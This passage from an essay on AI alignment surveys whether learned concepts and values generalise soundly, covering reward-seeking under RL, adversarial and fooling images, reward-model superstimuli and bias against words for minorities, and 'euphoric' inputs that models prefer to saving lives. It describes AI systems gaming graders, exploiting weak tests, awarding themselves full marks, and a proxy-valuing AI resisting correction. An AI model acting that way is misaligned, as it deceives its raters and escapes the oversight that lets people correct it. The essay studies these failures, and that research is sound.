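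Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and other models may differ. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. So training on reward doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking. The amount and variety of the training may matter.

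*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that variety in the training tasks connects a concept to what a model pursues. A habit of flattery earns reward in conversation and a habit of exploiting weak tests earns reward in programming, but working out what the grader wants earns reward in both.

Real concern for the user also works across many environments, so variety alone needn't favour the reward-seeker, but errors in the ratings do. If the ratings match the user's real interests in 98 cases out of 100, a caring model and a skilled reward-seeker get the same reward in those 98, and the reward-seeker gets more in the other two. Adding more cases of the same kind doesn't close this gap. Pretraining could help the caring model by making concern for the user common early on, since a common trait spreads faster than a rare one. Ratings accurate enough that the two cases hardly ever arise could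 also help.

### Attaching value to the concept itself

Byrnes has proposed a way to connect a concept to what an AI pursues without relying on rewarding behaviour. It is meant for a future AI built more like a brain, with one part that learns concepts and another that assigns a value to each thought. Byrnes compares it to a fan hearing their idol rave about the moon. Afterwards the moon seems wonderful to the fan, and so do moon posters and missions to the moon. The value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts. If "the moon" has a value of 10 and "a poster on the wall" has a value of 0, an evenly weighted thought of a moon poster has a value of 5.

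Developers would first let the AI learn from human language until it had a concept of human flourishing. They would then find the activity inside the AI that corresponds to the concept, give it a very high value, and perhaps set everything else to zero. A crude, related technique already exists. When Kwon steered a small model towards admiration, it admired people's work far more reliably, but it could also do so when they had explicitly asked for criticism.

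The difficulty is finding the right activity. Developers could play the AI videos and record what is active whenever somebody says "human flourishing", but they might then attach the value to people *saying* the phrase in videos rather than to flourishing itself. Byrnes accepts that this could happen and suggests studying the candidate concept closely before using it. A concept such as "I am being sincerely helpful" would be even harder to find this way, because developers would have to identify when the AI was being sincere, and an AI that was only seeking reward would look much the same.

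Byrnes doubts that an AI with the right value would talk itself into an easier one. People who love the moon don't tape a paper circle to the ceiling and convince themselves it is the moon, because they judge that plan by their current values. A commenter replied that judging plans by current values protects bad values equally well. Someone who already counts the paper circle as the moon will see any correction as a loss. An AI that valued the phrase "human flourishing" instead of human flourishing itself would likewise have a reason to resist correction. Developers would therefore need to discover the mistake after the AI became capable enough to have the concept but before it could stop them from changing its values.

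## Extreme inputs in image classifiers

Even if training attached an AI's concern to the right concept, the things that scored highest on that concept could be ones that nobody would count as examples. Image classifiers provide the best evidence of this, because anyone with a copy of one can search for its extreme inputs. Researchers have done so since 2013, and the flaw they found has shrunk in some networks but has not gone away.

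### How changes too small to see add up

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but good classifiers mislabelled them. Networks with different designs, trained on different pictures, often mislabelled the same altered image in the same way. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed what became one of the most popular explanations for these errors, along with a fast way to make such images.

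Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ measure how wrong a network with weights $\theta$ is about an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The *gradient sign method* leaves $\theta$ alone and changes the image to increase $J$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For each pixel, the gradient shows whether brightening or darkening it would increase the network's error. The method uses only this direction, so every pixel changes by the same small amount $\epsilon$.

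To explain why this works, Goodfellow and colleagues considered a simple classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the image has $n$ values and the weights have an average size of $m$, the method shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the shift in the score grows with the number of pixels.

A made-up example shows how large it can get. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side contains 150,528 values. Suppose they run from 0 to 1 and every weight has a size of 0.01. Changing each value by 0.004, about one step on the 255-step scale that image files use, shifts the score by

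$$0.004 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 6,$$

which is enough to multiply the odds of a label by about 400. If each value instead goes up or down at random by the same amount, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by only about 0.016. A photograph can therefore be full of ordinary noise without any trouble, while a much fainter pattern chosen for the purpose ruins the classification.

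Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A simple classifier of this kind, trained to tell 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on the altered ones. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. The changes were larger here, a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits easily. Training the network on digits with random noise hardly helped.

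A weighted sum works like the rule "the bigger, the better", because its score keeps rising as long as the input moves in the right direction. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a network whose units respond only to inputs near a learned centre, like the bell curves in the explanation of peak shift. It still mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was just 1.2%. But such networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that resisted the attack were hard to train.

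Later work found that the linear explanation is incomplete. Many networks behave linearly only within small regions of image space. The explanation assumes that a photograph and its altered version lie in the same region, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they don't. The network's response is also less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The idea that many small effects add up still explains well why having so many inputs is dangerous, but it doesn't describe what a deep network does with them.

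### Building an image from noise

Feature visualization began as a way to find out what a part of a network responds to. If $a_i(x)$ is how active unit $i$ is when the network processes image $x$, the aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a_i(x).$$

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives this objective and the usual way to pursue it, gradient ascent on the input. The search usually stops at a local peak, since checking every image is impractical.

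If nothing else constrains the search, it produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the unit responds strongly (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, *Feature Visualization*, 2017). The search maximizes only the unit's activity, and photographs make up a tiny part of all possible images, so most ways of raising the activity use combinations of pixels that never occur in a photograph. The network's design probably contributes too, because layers that move across the image in steps of several pixels create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the patterns form.

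Researchers get readable pictures by adding a constraint. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes noise but also weakens real edges. They can also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that patterns that depend on exact pixel positions stop working but features such as ears remain recognisable. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels and rotated them by up to 5 degrees. A third option is to use a separate model of what real images look like. This produces the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the other model.

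The familiar pictures of dog faces and eyes are therefore weak evidence that the input a network responds to most strongly looks like a dog, because they show only the best input among those the researchers allowed. Recent methods still rely on such constraints. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes a search for images that match a network's internal direction for concepts such as "cat" or "pool table". Searching for similarity alone often produced fine-grained artefacts like those in adversarial examples. Adding Olah and colleagues' random shifts and rotations produced images with exaggerated features of the right concept. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adds further constraints, taken from the statistics of real photographs, because older methods often produce artefacts or repeated patterns.

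These exaggerated features look a lot like a supernormal stimulus, such as the giant egg that a gull prefers to its own. But they look alike partly because the researchers ruled out inputs that looked like noise. Biologists also choose which dummies to show an animal, and they have not been able to use gradient ascent to find what a gull responds to most strongly.

### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested how confident a classifier could be about images that people found meaningless. They mostly used a search modelled on evolution, randomly mutating a population of images and keeping those that a network scored highest for each class. For a network trained to read digits, the search took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that the network classified as a particular digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

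A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations of mutating individual pixels, the median confidence was 21.59%, though 45 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. When the researchers instead used a drawing program that tends to produce symmetrical, repetitive patterns, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs.

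Once people know the label, they can often see where the score comes from. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, the "starfish" has orange on blue, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. Many of the images repeat one element. The drawing program tends to produce repetition, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies to test whether they affected the score. In many images the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had raised the score, even though no real remote control has endless buttons. This is perhaps the closest parallel to the gull's giant egg in early work on classifiers.

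Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the task was the cause. The network had to tell 1,000 classes apart, which it could do by finding whatever was distinctive about each one, without learning everything that makes something a starfish. Its training also included no category for "none of these". The region of image space it assigned to starfish could therefore be much larger than the region real starfish photographs occupied.

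Goodfellow and colleagues found that fooling a network takes even less effort. They gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on digits, and it assigned more than 50% confidence to a single digit for 98.35% of them. A network trained on small photographs most often classified noise as a frog and never as an aeroplane, but a single gradient step towards "aeroplane" fooled it in about a quarter of attempts.

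### Patterns that really do predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that at least some of what the network has learned is meaningful. They took small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, and altered each one slightly so that a trained network would assign it to a different class. They then relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and to a person nearly all the labels looked wrong.

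They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless, the network should have done no better than chance (10%).

| How they chose the new label | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| No alteration, correct labels | 95.3% |
| At random | 63.3% |
| Always the same wrong class for each true class | 43.7% |

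In the last and most surprising result, the network got 43.7% right even though everything a person could see in the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer. It must have learned from faint patterns that also occur in real photographs and help to tell a cat from a dog.

Ilyas and colleagues define these patterns precisely. Let $y$ be 1 for a cat and −1 for anything else, and let $f(x)$ measure how strongly a pattern is present, with an average of zero. The pattern is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is useful but *non-robust* if the worst small change $\delta$ to each image reverses this:

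$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0 .$$

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful pattern, robust or not. When the researchers removed most of the non-robust patterns from the training images, ordinary training produced a much more robust network. They acknowledge that adversarial examples have other causes too, since another researcher had made some that do not use such patterns.

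A non-robust pattern works much like a cue. It reliably accompanies cats in the photographs the network learned from, just as a patch of red accompanies a rival in a robin's territory. A learned concept may be built partly from cues that people cannot see, so the contrast between crude innate cues and rich learned concepts is less sharp than it seems.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples because the directions they use for different concepts overlap, which would let a small push strengthen "cat" and weaken "dog" at once. In their toy models, changing the overlap changed how robust the network was, and training for robustness changed the overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) partly supports this, reporting that overlap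 is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job is about a language model, so it doesn't settle whether overlap makes image classifiers vulnerable.

### How much of image space counts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the variety among images that a network confidently classifies as cats. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. For each class, they studied all the points to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 of belonging to that class.

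To sample these points they started from random noise and used gradient ascent on the class probability, keeping every pixel within its permitted range. They stopped as soon as the probability passed 0.9. They then found the directions in which the resulting images varied, and the variance $\lambda_j$ along each one, and calculated the *participation ratio*:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

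$d$ is 3,072 if the images vary equally in all 3,072 directions, and 1 if they vary in only one. If they vary in two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, $d$ is $100/82$, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in the first.

$d$ was about 3,060 for a standard network that classified 94.78% of ordinary test photographs correctly, and about 10 for natural photographs of a single class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The gap was wider at higher resolution, where the images accepted by another standard network spanned more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions and photographs of a class spanned roughly 20.

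Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, which is why the paper's title speaks of exponential misalignment. It also suggests why adversarial examples are so easy to find. If the images that count as "cat" extend in almost every direction, then nearly any image, including a photograph of a dog, has one of them close by. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for a simplified case in which the accepted set is an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ in a space of dimension $D$. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

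$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\!\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With $D = 3{,}072$ and the radii they chose, this falls from about 500 when $d$ is small to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. Two random images have an expected squared distance of 512.

The figure of 3,060 mostly reflects the fact that almost any piece of static is close to an image the network classifies as a cat. The samples began as noise, which varies equally in every direction, and the search barely had to change them before the network classified them as cats. The comparison with photographs is also not quite like for like. People recognise cats in cartoons and in photographs with a little noise on every pixel, so the images a person would call a cat vary more than a collection of cat photographs does. But this can't explain the gap, because the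 network's samples look like static and no person would call them cats.

### A model that learned from captions

A classifier with ten labels gets very little information about what a cat is. An AI that learns from language gets far more, which is the main reason to hope that its concept of a person will be sound. CLIP is a partial test of this hope because it learned from images paired with text. It scores how well any image matches any description by computing one list of numbers from the image and another from the text, then taking the cosine of the angle between them.

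Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that scored at least 0.6. Natural images typically score about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. The sampled images were therefore all extreme inputs, scoring about twice as high as a typical natural image.

The gap was about as large as before. Small images that matched "a photo of a cat" spanned about 2,650 of 3,072 dimensions, while photographs of cats spanned 10. Full-sized images that matched descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" spanned more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while the corresponding photographs spanned about 20. All the samples looked like noise to a person.

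Salvatore and colleagues also searched for images that matched a string of random letters. No photograph shows what the string describes, since it doesn't describe anything. Yet the search found matching images, and they were statistically indistinguishable in dimension from those for a real description. If the meaning of "bedroom" limited which images could score highly, a meaningful description should have done better than gibberish. (The numbers are so close to the maximum that the test might miss a small difference.)

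This is evidence against the idea that learning from language is enough to give a concept firm boundaries. CLIP was trained only to match real images with the right text. The captions contained nothing about why a square of static isn't a bedroom, because people rarely caption static. The same is probably true of most things that people find too obvious to write down.

The implications for a model that learns from text alone are less clear. Nobody can change a word by one part in 255, and replacing even one word usually makes a difference that a reader can see. Text also includes arguments about where a category ends, as the smiley-face case illustrated, whereas captions seldom do. Salvatore and colleagues leave language to future work, though they think it likely that enormous numbers of gibberish passages would lead a language model to predict any given next word. Tigges and colleagues'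 specially written texts give this some support, since they made neurons fire more strongly than any ordinary text did. But a neuron is much less than a concept of a person, so the CLIP result is a reason to test language models and does not show how they behave.

### Training on the mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make networks harder to fool by labelling fooling images as a new class and retraining the networks on them. This did not help the digit network. After 15 rounds, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, the search could still find new ones that the network mistook for digits with 99.99% confidence.

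Retraining worked better on photographs, where the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had drawn with the same program into the fooling class. It had partly learned to detect the drawing program, much as the army's tank classifier learned to detect the weather.

*Adversarial training* builds the search into training itself. In the notation used above, it looks for weights that solve

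$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner part finds the small change $\delta$ that most increases the network's loss on each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' early version reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%.

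Aleksander Madry and colleagues later improved the method by using many small steps to find each damaging change. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024), when they attacked a digit network trained this way, they needed much larger changes to succeed. These changes often made sense to a person, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 7 or a 4. The changes still included some meaningless specks, and other kinds of attack still worked.

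Salvatore and colleagues measured how far this progress has gone. They examined 18 networks of varying robustness, meaning the share of test photographs that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 parts in 255. The more robust networks accepted a smaller variety of images, although nobody had trained them to do so. These are four of the 18:

| Photographs classified correctly under attack | Dimensions of selected classes | Classes whose samples looked right to people |
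|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 on average | None |
| 43% | Dog 1,397, frog 3,016 | None |
| 60% | Horse 289, dog 307 | Horse, dog |
| 71% | Deer 80, dog 133, horse 140 | Deer, dog, horse |

In the last network, a search that starts from noise and aims only at "deer" can end at something that looks like a deer. This is the most encouraging result in this literature for anyone who hopes that learned concepts can be made sound. However, even the most robust networks had a dimension of about 250, averaged over all ten classes, compared with about 10 for photographs. The search also stopped once the network was 90% confident, so it doesn't show which image the network would rate as the best deer. And the link between low dimension and robustness is a correlation across existing networks, so reducing the dimension directly might not make a network robust.

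A comment on Davis's post raises a labelling problem that better networks would not solve. Adversarial training requires the right label for each altered image, and developers get it by assuming that a small change to the pixels doesn't change the label. No similar rule exists for how good a situation is for people, so developers would have to ask people about arbitrary cases. This is slow, and people's judgements might have the same kind of flaw. For the concept of a person, people already disagree about how to label difficult cases such as uploads.

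### Whether people have the same weakness

If human vision has such inputs too, then a concept can have them and still be reliable enough for everyday life. Some evidence suggests that people at least notice what classifiers respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did well above chance for most of the images. But guessing that a computer would label a picture of static "starfish" is different from seeing a starfish in it.

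Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo came closer to testing what people see. According to Davis, they first made classifiers more robust with adversarial training, then searched for small image changes that altered the classifiers' answers. They showed the resulting images to people for up to 0.8 seconds. The changes also altered people's judgements of which animal was in the picture, while random changes of the same size had no effect.

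Gaziv and colleagues measured the distance between two images as the square root of the summed squared differences in pixel values. By this measure, the changes that fooled people had a size of up to 30, while two typical photographs are about 130 apart. Changing every pixel value by one step in 255 can be enough to fool an ordinary network. That change has a size of only about 1.5, so the changes that fooled people were up to 20 times larger.

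People's weakness therefore looks real but much less severe. The experiment may understate it, because nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain. Gaziv and colleagues had to design the images for a network and hope they would also work on people. A search aimed directly at human vision might or might not find smaller changes that work.

People are more robust than ordinary networks, so making networks more like people might make them more robust too. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this idea on 144 image models in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, using 105 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with recordings from the visual system, others compare its behaviour with people's, and the rest measure how well it performs on difficult images. They then attacked every model by changing its input images by at most one part in 255.

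Average likeness to humans barely predicted robustness. Similarity in behaviour explained about 6% of the variation in robustness under the weakest attack and essentially none under the strongest. Similarity to the brain explained slightly more, 9% and 3% respectively.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better. Models were more robust if they processed texture the way biological vision does, or if they relied on an object's shape when its shape and texture conflicted. Models that could still recognise an object after its shape had been broken up, which people find hard, tended to be less robust. Hoak and colleagues found that robust models had similar profiles across the benchmarks, while the profiles of fragile models varied widely.

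So a network can agree with people about many pictures and still differ from them on extreme inputs. This weakens a natural argument for optimism about a language model's concept of a person, that the model already answers most questions about people as we would.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about

Davis quotes a 2018 exchange in which Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training on human feedback, disagreed about whether better training would eventually remove these flaws. Yudkowsky expected any function learned by gradient descent to contain "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical of the training data but that the function gets wrong. He thought a sufficiently powerful intelligence could find them. He supported work on the problem and suggested giving Goodfellow a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it well. But he wrote that "you cannot iron out the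 squiggles just by using more computing power", at least not with any realistic amount of it.

Christiano's best guess was that a network needs to be larger, and trained on more data, to classify *every* slightly altered photograph correctly than to classify most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

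Davis describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that helps show why getting most cases right is so much easier than getting all of them right. They trained a network on a million points to tell which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point was on, in a space of many dimensions. The network made no errors on 10 million new points. But its boundary between the spheres was in the wrong place along most directions, so it would assign some points on each sphere to the other. Random testing had almost no chance of finding these points.

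Davis, who claims no expertise in the field, thought in 2024 that Gaziv and colleagues' result favoured Christiano. If attacks on a robust network also work on people, the network must have learned something close to what people see. The rise from 0% to 71% in the share of photographs that networks still classify correctly after an attack also favours Christiano. Salvatore and colleagues' results favour Yudkowsky, because after more than a decade of work on the problem, even the best networks still accept a far wider variety of images than people do. Neither side has clearly won, since nobody knows how much more data and capacity networks would need for Christiano's prediction to come true.

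Their predictions were also slightly different. Christiano's claim was about small changes to natural photographs, which adversarial training covers. Yudkowsky was worried about anything a powerful intelligence could find, including inputs far from any photograph. A network could correctly classify every slightly altered picture of a person and still give its highest score to something that is nothing like a person.

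## Extreme inputs in learned models of preference

A classifier scores how much something looks like a person, but an AI that cares about people also has to judge what is good for them. Reward models come closer to doing that, because they learn to score how good an answer is. They also have extreme inputs. A model's vocabulary is finite, so researchers could score every word in it individually, which nobody can do with every possible picture.

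### Every possible one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models, most of them near the top of a public leaderboard, with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They recorded the score each model gave every possible one-token answer in its vocabulary. A *token* is the unit of text a model reads, usually a word or part of one. The models built on Gemma have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens and those built on Llama 3 about 128,000, including scraps of computer code, emoji and blank space.

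This search covered every token, so it couldn't miss the best answer, as gradient ascent can. The table shows results for two small models from the same developer, leaving out repeats of the same word.

| | Gemma-based model | Llama-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | LOVE (4.56), felicity (4.47), sonder (4.22), Wonder (4.19), HOPE (4.16) | freedom (3.36), LOVE (3.25), LIFE (3.20), CONNECTION (2.97), imagination (2.84) |
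| Among the lowest | Slurs, "Hitler", and words for rape and murder (about −9.5) | Fragments of code, such as ".assertFalse" (−11.43) |

None of the winners resembles the static that often results from searching for an image classifier's extreme inputs. The oddest is "sonder", but even that is closely related to concern for strangers. The writer John Koenig coined it in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid and complex as one's own.

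To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used a website where volunteers choose which of two things they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices about more than 7,000 things, people and ideas, and the researchers had the reward models score the same items. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$. If two rankings put $C$ pairs of items in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

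$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Two reward models agreed on roughly 78% of pairs (average $\tau$ = 0.55), while a reward model and the volunteers agreed on about 65% (average $\tau$ = 0.29). Guessing would give 50%.

"Unconditional love" scored highest in five of the ten models, and "Compassion" and "Imagination" each scored highest in one. In another model the top item was *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics, and in another it was "Sports bra". That last model presumably represents the concept of a sports bra accurately, but its training comparisons probably never set sports bras against love, so they didn't correct the score.

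The volunteers ranked the universe first and breathing about seventeenth, while the models ranked both around 320th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that models that learn values from language alone may miss what people know from having bodies. People seldom write about how good it is to breathe, just as they seldom write captions for static. Some of the disagreement may come from the volunteers, who are not a representative sample.

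### Rewording the question and lengthening the answer

Asking for the "best" thing instead of the "greatest" changed the scores very little. Asking for the "worst" thing did not simply reverse them. Many tokens scored badly on both the "greatest" and "worst" questions, as expected for scraps of code, and a few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder".

The rewording also changed which words the models distinguished most sharply. When the question asked for the best thing, scores differed more among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones. When it asked for the worst thing, scores differed more among unpleasant words on average, though only half the models clearly showed this pattern. Christian and colleagues point out that developers usually ask raters which answer is better, never which is worse. This could leave a reward model poor at telling a bad answer from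 a terrible one.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, partly because pleasant words are more common in English. But for the "worst" question, the effect remained in eight of the ten models after the researchers allowed for this. Familiarity seems to act as a cue, even though it has little to do with whether an answer is right.

There are too many possible longer answers to score them all, so the researchers searched for high-scoring ones by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. In the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored 4.56 alone and 9.05 when surrounded by the asterisks that mark bold type, presumably because raters often preferred answers that used bold. The high-scoring longer answers were ungrammatical mixtures of affection, congratulations to the reader and remarks about the question being subjective. One ended "This famous response WINS!", which recalls the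 model in Zhong's experiment that learned to award itself full marks.

Christian and colleagues call these answers linguistic "superstimuli", and the comparison with the gull's giant egg is fair. The winning answers are still about love, but they contain more of the features that usually accompany good answers than any sensible person would include.

### Words for groups of people

Some of the lowest scores went to ordinary nouns for groups of people. The Gemma-based model gave "blacks" −9.25, almost the same as "killers" at −9.31. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" scored −11.31, and only ".assertFalse" scored lower. A word for rape scored higher, at −10.68. Under the formula used to train reward models, that 0.63-point gap corresponds to a prediction that raters would choose the word for rape over "homosexuals" as the greatest thing ever about 65% of the time.

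Asking for a single word does not fully explain these results. Volunteers on the website ranked "Black people" about 203rd, but its average rank across the reward models was 6,591st.

Christian and colleagues suspect that the training comparisons are the cause. Words for minorities often appear in hateful or unsafe answers, which raters reject, and less often in the answers they choose, so such a word becomes a cue for a bad answer. One result from the search for longer answers supports this explanation. In the Gemma-based model, some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question contained the word "Jews". If the model had learned that Jewish people were bad, the word should have scored well as an answer to the "worst" question. The low scores on both suggest that the model had learned to avoid the word itself.

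The language model underneath a reward model may have a rich concept of a person, and represent gay people as people, yet the reward model's score can still fall when a word for them appears. Developers use that score to shape a model's behaviour. Suppose a user mentions being gay while asking for help after a bereavement. A reward model with this flaw could favour a reply that avoids the user's sexuality over one that acknowledges it. A model trained on such scores might learn to be a little less attentive to people from the groups that raters most often saw mentioned in hateful text.

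It is unclear whether this happens in finished models. Christian and colleagues tested single words, which lack the context of a real reply, and did not test how the reward models affect the language models that developers train with them.

### Inputs that a model prefers to everything else

A reward model scores answers for others to use. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues, applies a similar search to language models' own expressed preferences.

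The researchers showed a model two "experiences", such as two conversations with users, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They did this with 56 models. From many such choices they estimated an average value $\mu$ for each experience and a spread $\sigma$, which reflects how much the model's valuation varies. The chance that the model picks A over B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

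where $\Phi$ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversations with a user in crisis had a value of −1.34 and attempts to get round the model's safeguards −1.63. If both had a spread of 1, the model would pick the crisis as the happier experience about 58% of the time.

The researchers then searched for the inputs that a model would prefer most, which they call *euphorics*. For text, they used reinforcement learning with the model's own choices as the signal. The resulting text for Qwen 2.5 72B begins with "Warm sunlight filtering through leaves" and goes on to children's laughter, fresh bread, soft grass, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea. In contrived comparisons, models chose text like this over saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 20* adds that models preferred descriptions of a cosy afternoon to curing cancer.

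For images, the researchers used gradient ascent on the pixels. *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, describes a 500-step run on Qwen 2.5 VL 72B that started from noise. The image's value began near −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps, and settled near 4.5. To a person, the finished images still looked like coloured noise. The models described them as kittens, baby pandas, smiley-faces and a smiling woman holding a laughing baby.

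Yudkowsky had worried about a machine that preferred tiny smiley-faces to happy people. These models' preferences were even further removed from happy people, since what they preferred only *seemed* to them to contain smiley-faces. When a model ranked 30 images together with 644 written descriptions, it placed the euphoric images above at least 97% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends".

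The search had used only the choices between pairs, but other measures also changed. According to *AI "Euphorics" Experiments*, the models' average rating of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more cheerful. Their performance on standard tests of ability hardly changed, so the images had not simply confused them.

The same guide describes a test of whether models would seek the images out. A model chose repeatedly among four options, which led to euphoric images, pleasant photographs, unpleasant photographs and images designed to be disliked. It was not told what each option led to, and it had to try each one once before choosing freely. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models chose the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

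A euphoric image made for one model had little or no effect on another, unlike many ordinary adversarial examples. These images seem to depend on something specific to each model, so comparing a model's ratings with a second model's could often reveal which images the first overrates.

### Feeling, preference or performance

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism of this research, questioning what the models' choices measure. It also examines two other studies that report something like pleasure or emotion in language models. Williams, a philosopher who had held a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, accepts that the models' choices are fairly consistent. But a model could choose consistently without any state that works like pleasure, because it has preferences, judges some things to be more valuable than others, or is playing a character who would be happy.

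The wording of the question makes role-play a serious possibility. "Which one of these experiences made you more happy" presupposes that the model can be happy, so it may prompt the model to answer as someone who can. *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports a similar doubt from Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, who thinks it is unclear whether a model expresses feelings of its own or represents what a helpful assistant would feel.

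Ren and colleagues also gave models a command that ended the conversation, and models used it more often in conversations they rated as unhappy. Williams notes that this connection was much stronger in some models than in others. It may also reflect training, since a model that has learned which requests are inappropriate might both end those conversations and report disliking them.

Williams adds that the researchers did not test whether a model acts to get more of what it supposedly enjoys. That is a fair comment on the ordinary conversations, but the experiment with four options looks like such a test. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes attributing a state like welfare to a model only if several measures agree and the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The euphoric images meet the first condition reasonably well. The repeated choices are some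 evidence for the second, though choosing an image again is not very different from preferring it in the first place.

Much of this dispute doesn't affect whether care could end at a stand-in. An AI doesn't need to feel pleasure to pursue what it scores highest. If Williams is right that the choices may express preferences or judgements of value, they are closer to what an AI might act on, and it matters just as much that static can rank highest. Role-play would make a bigger difference, because a model might answer differently as a happy assistant than when it controlled something that people depended on.

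The wording of the question also matters, because a person can truthfully say that a warm afternoon made them happier than news of a medical breakthrough and still think the breakthrough far more important. A preference for cosy text over a human life is more troubling, but the comparison was hypothetical.

### Why the words stay recognisable and the pixels don't

Searches of text and of images produced very different results, partly because there are far more possible images than possible answers. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000 can make about $10^{108}$ answers. A colour image 256 pixels on a side has 196,608 values, each with 256 possible levels, which allows about $10^{473{,}000}$ images.

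| What the researchers searched | Possible inputs | What came out on top |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | About $10^5$ | "LOVE", "freedom" |
| Answers of about 20 tokens | About $10^{108}$ | Ungrammatical praise of love |
| Colour images, 256 × 256 pixels | About $10^{473{,}000}$ | Coloured noise |

Size can't be the whole explanation, because pixels, unlike words, also allow the tiny changes that make adversarial examples possible.

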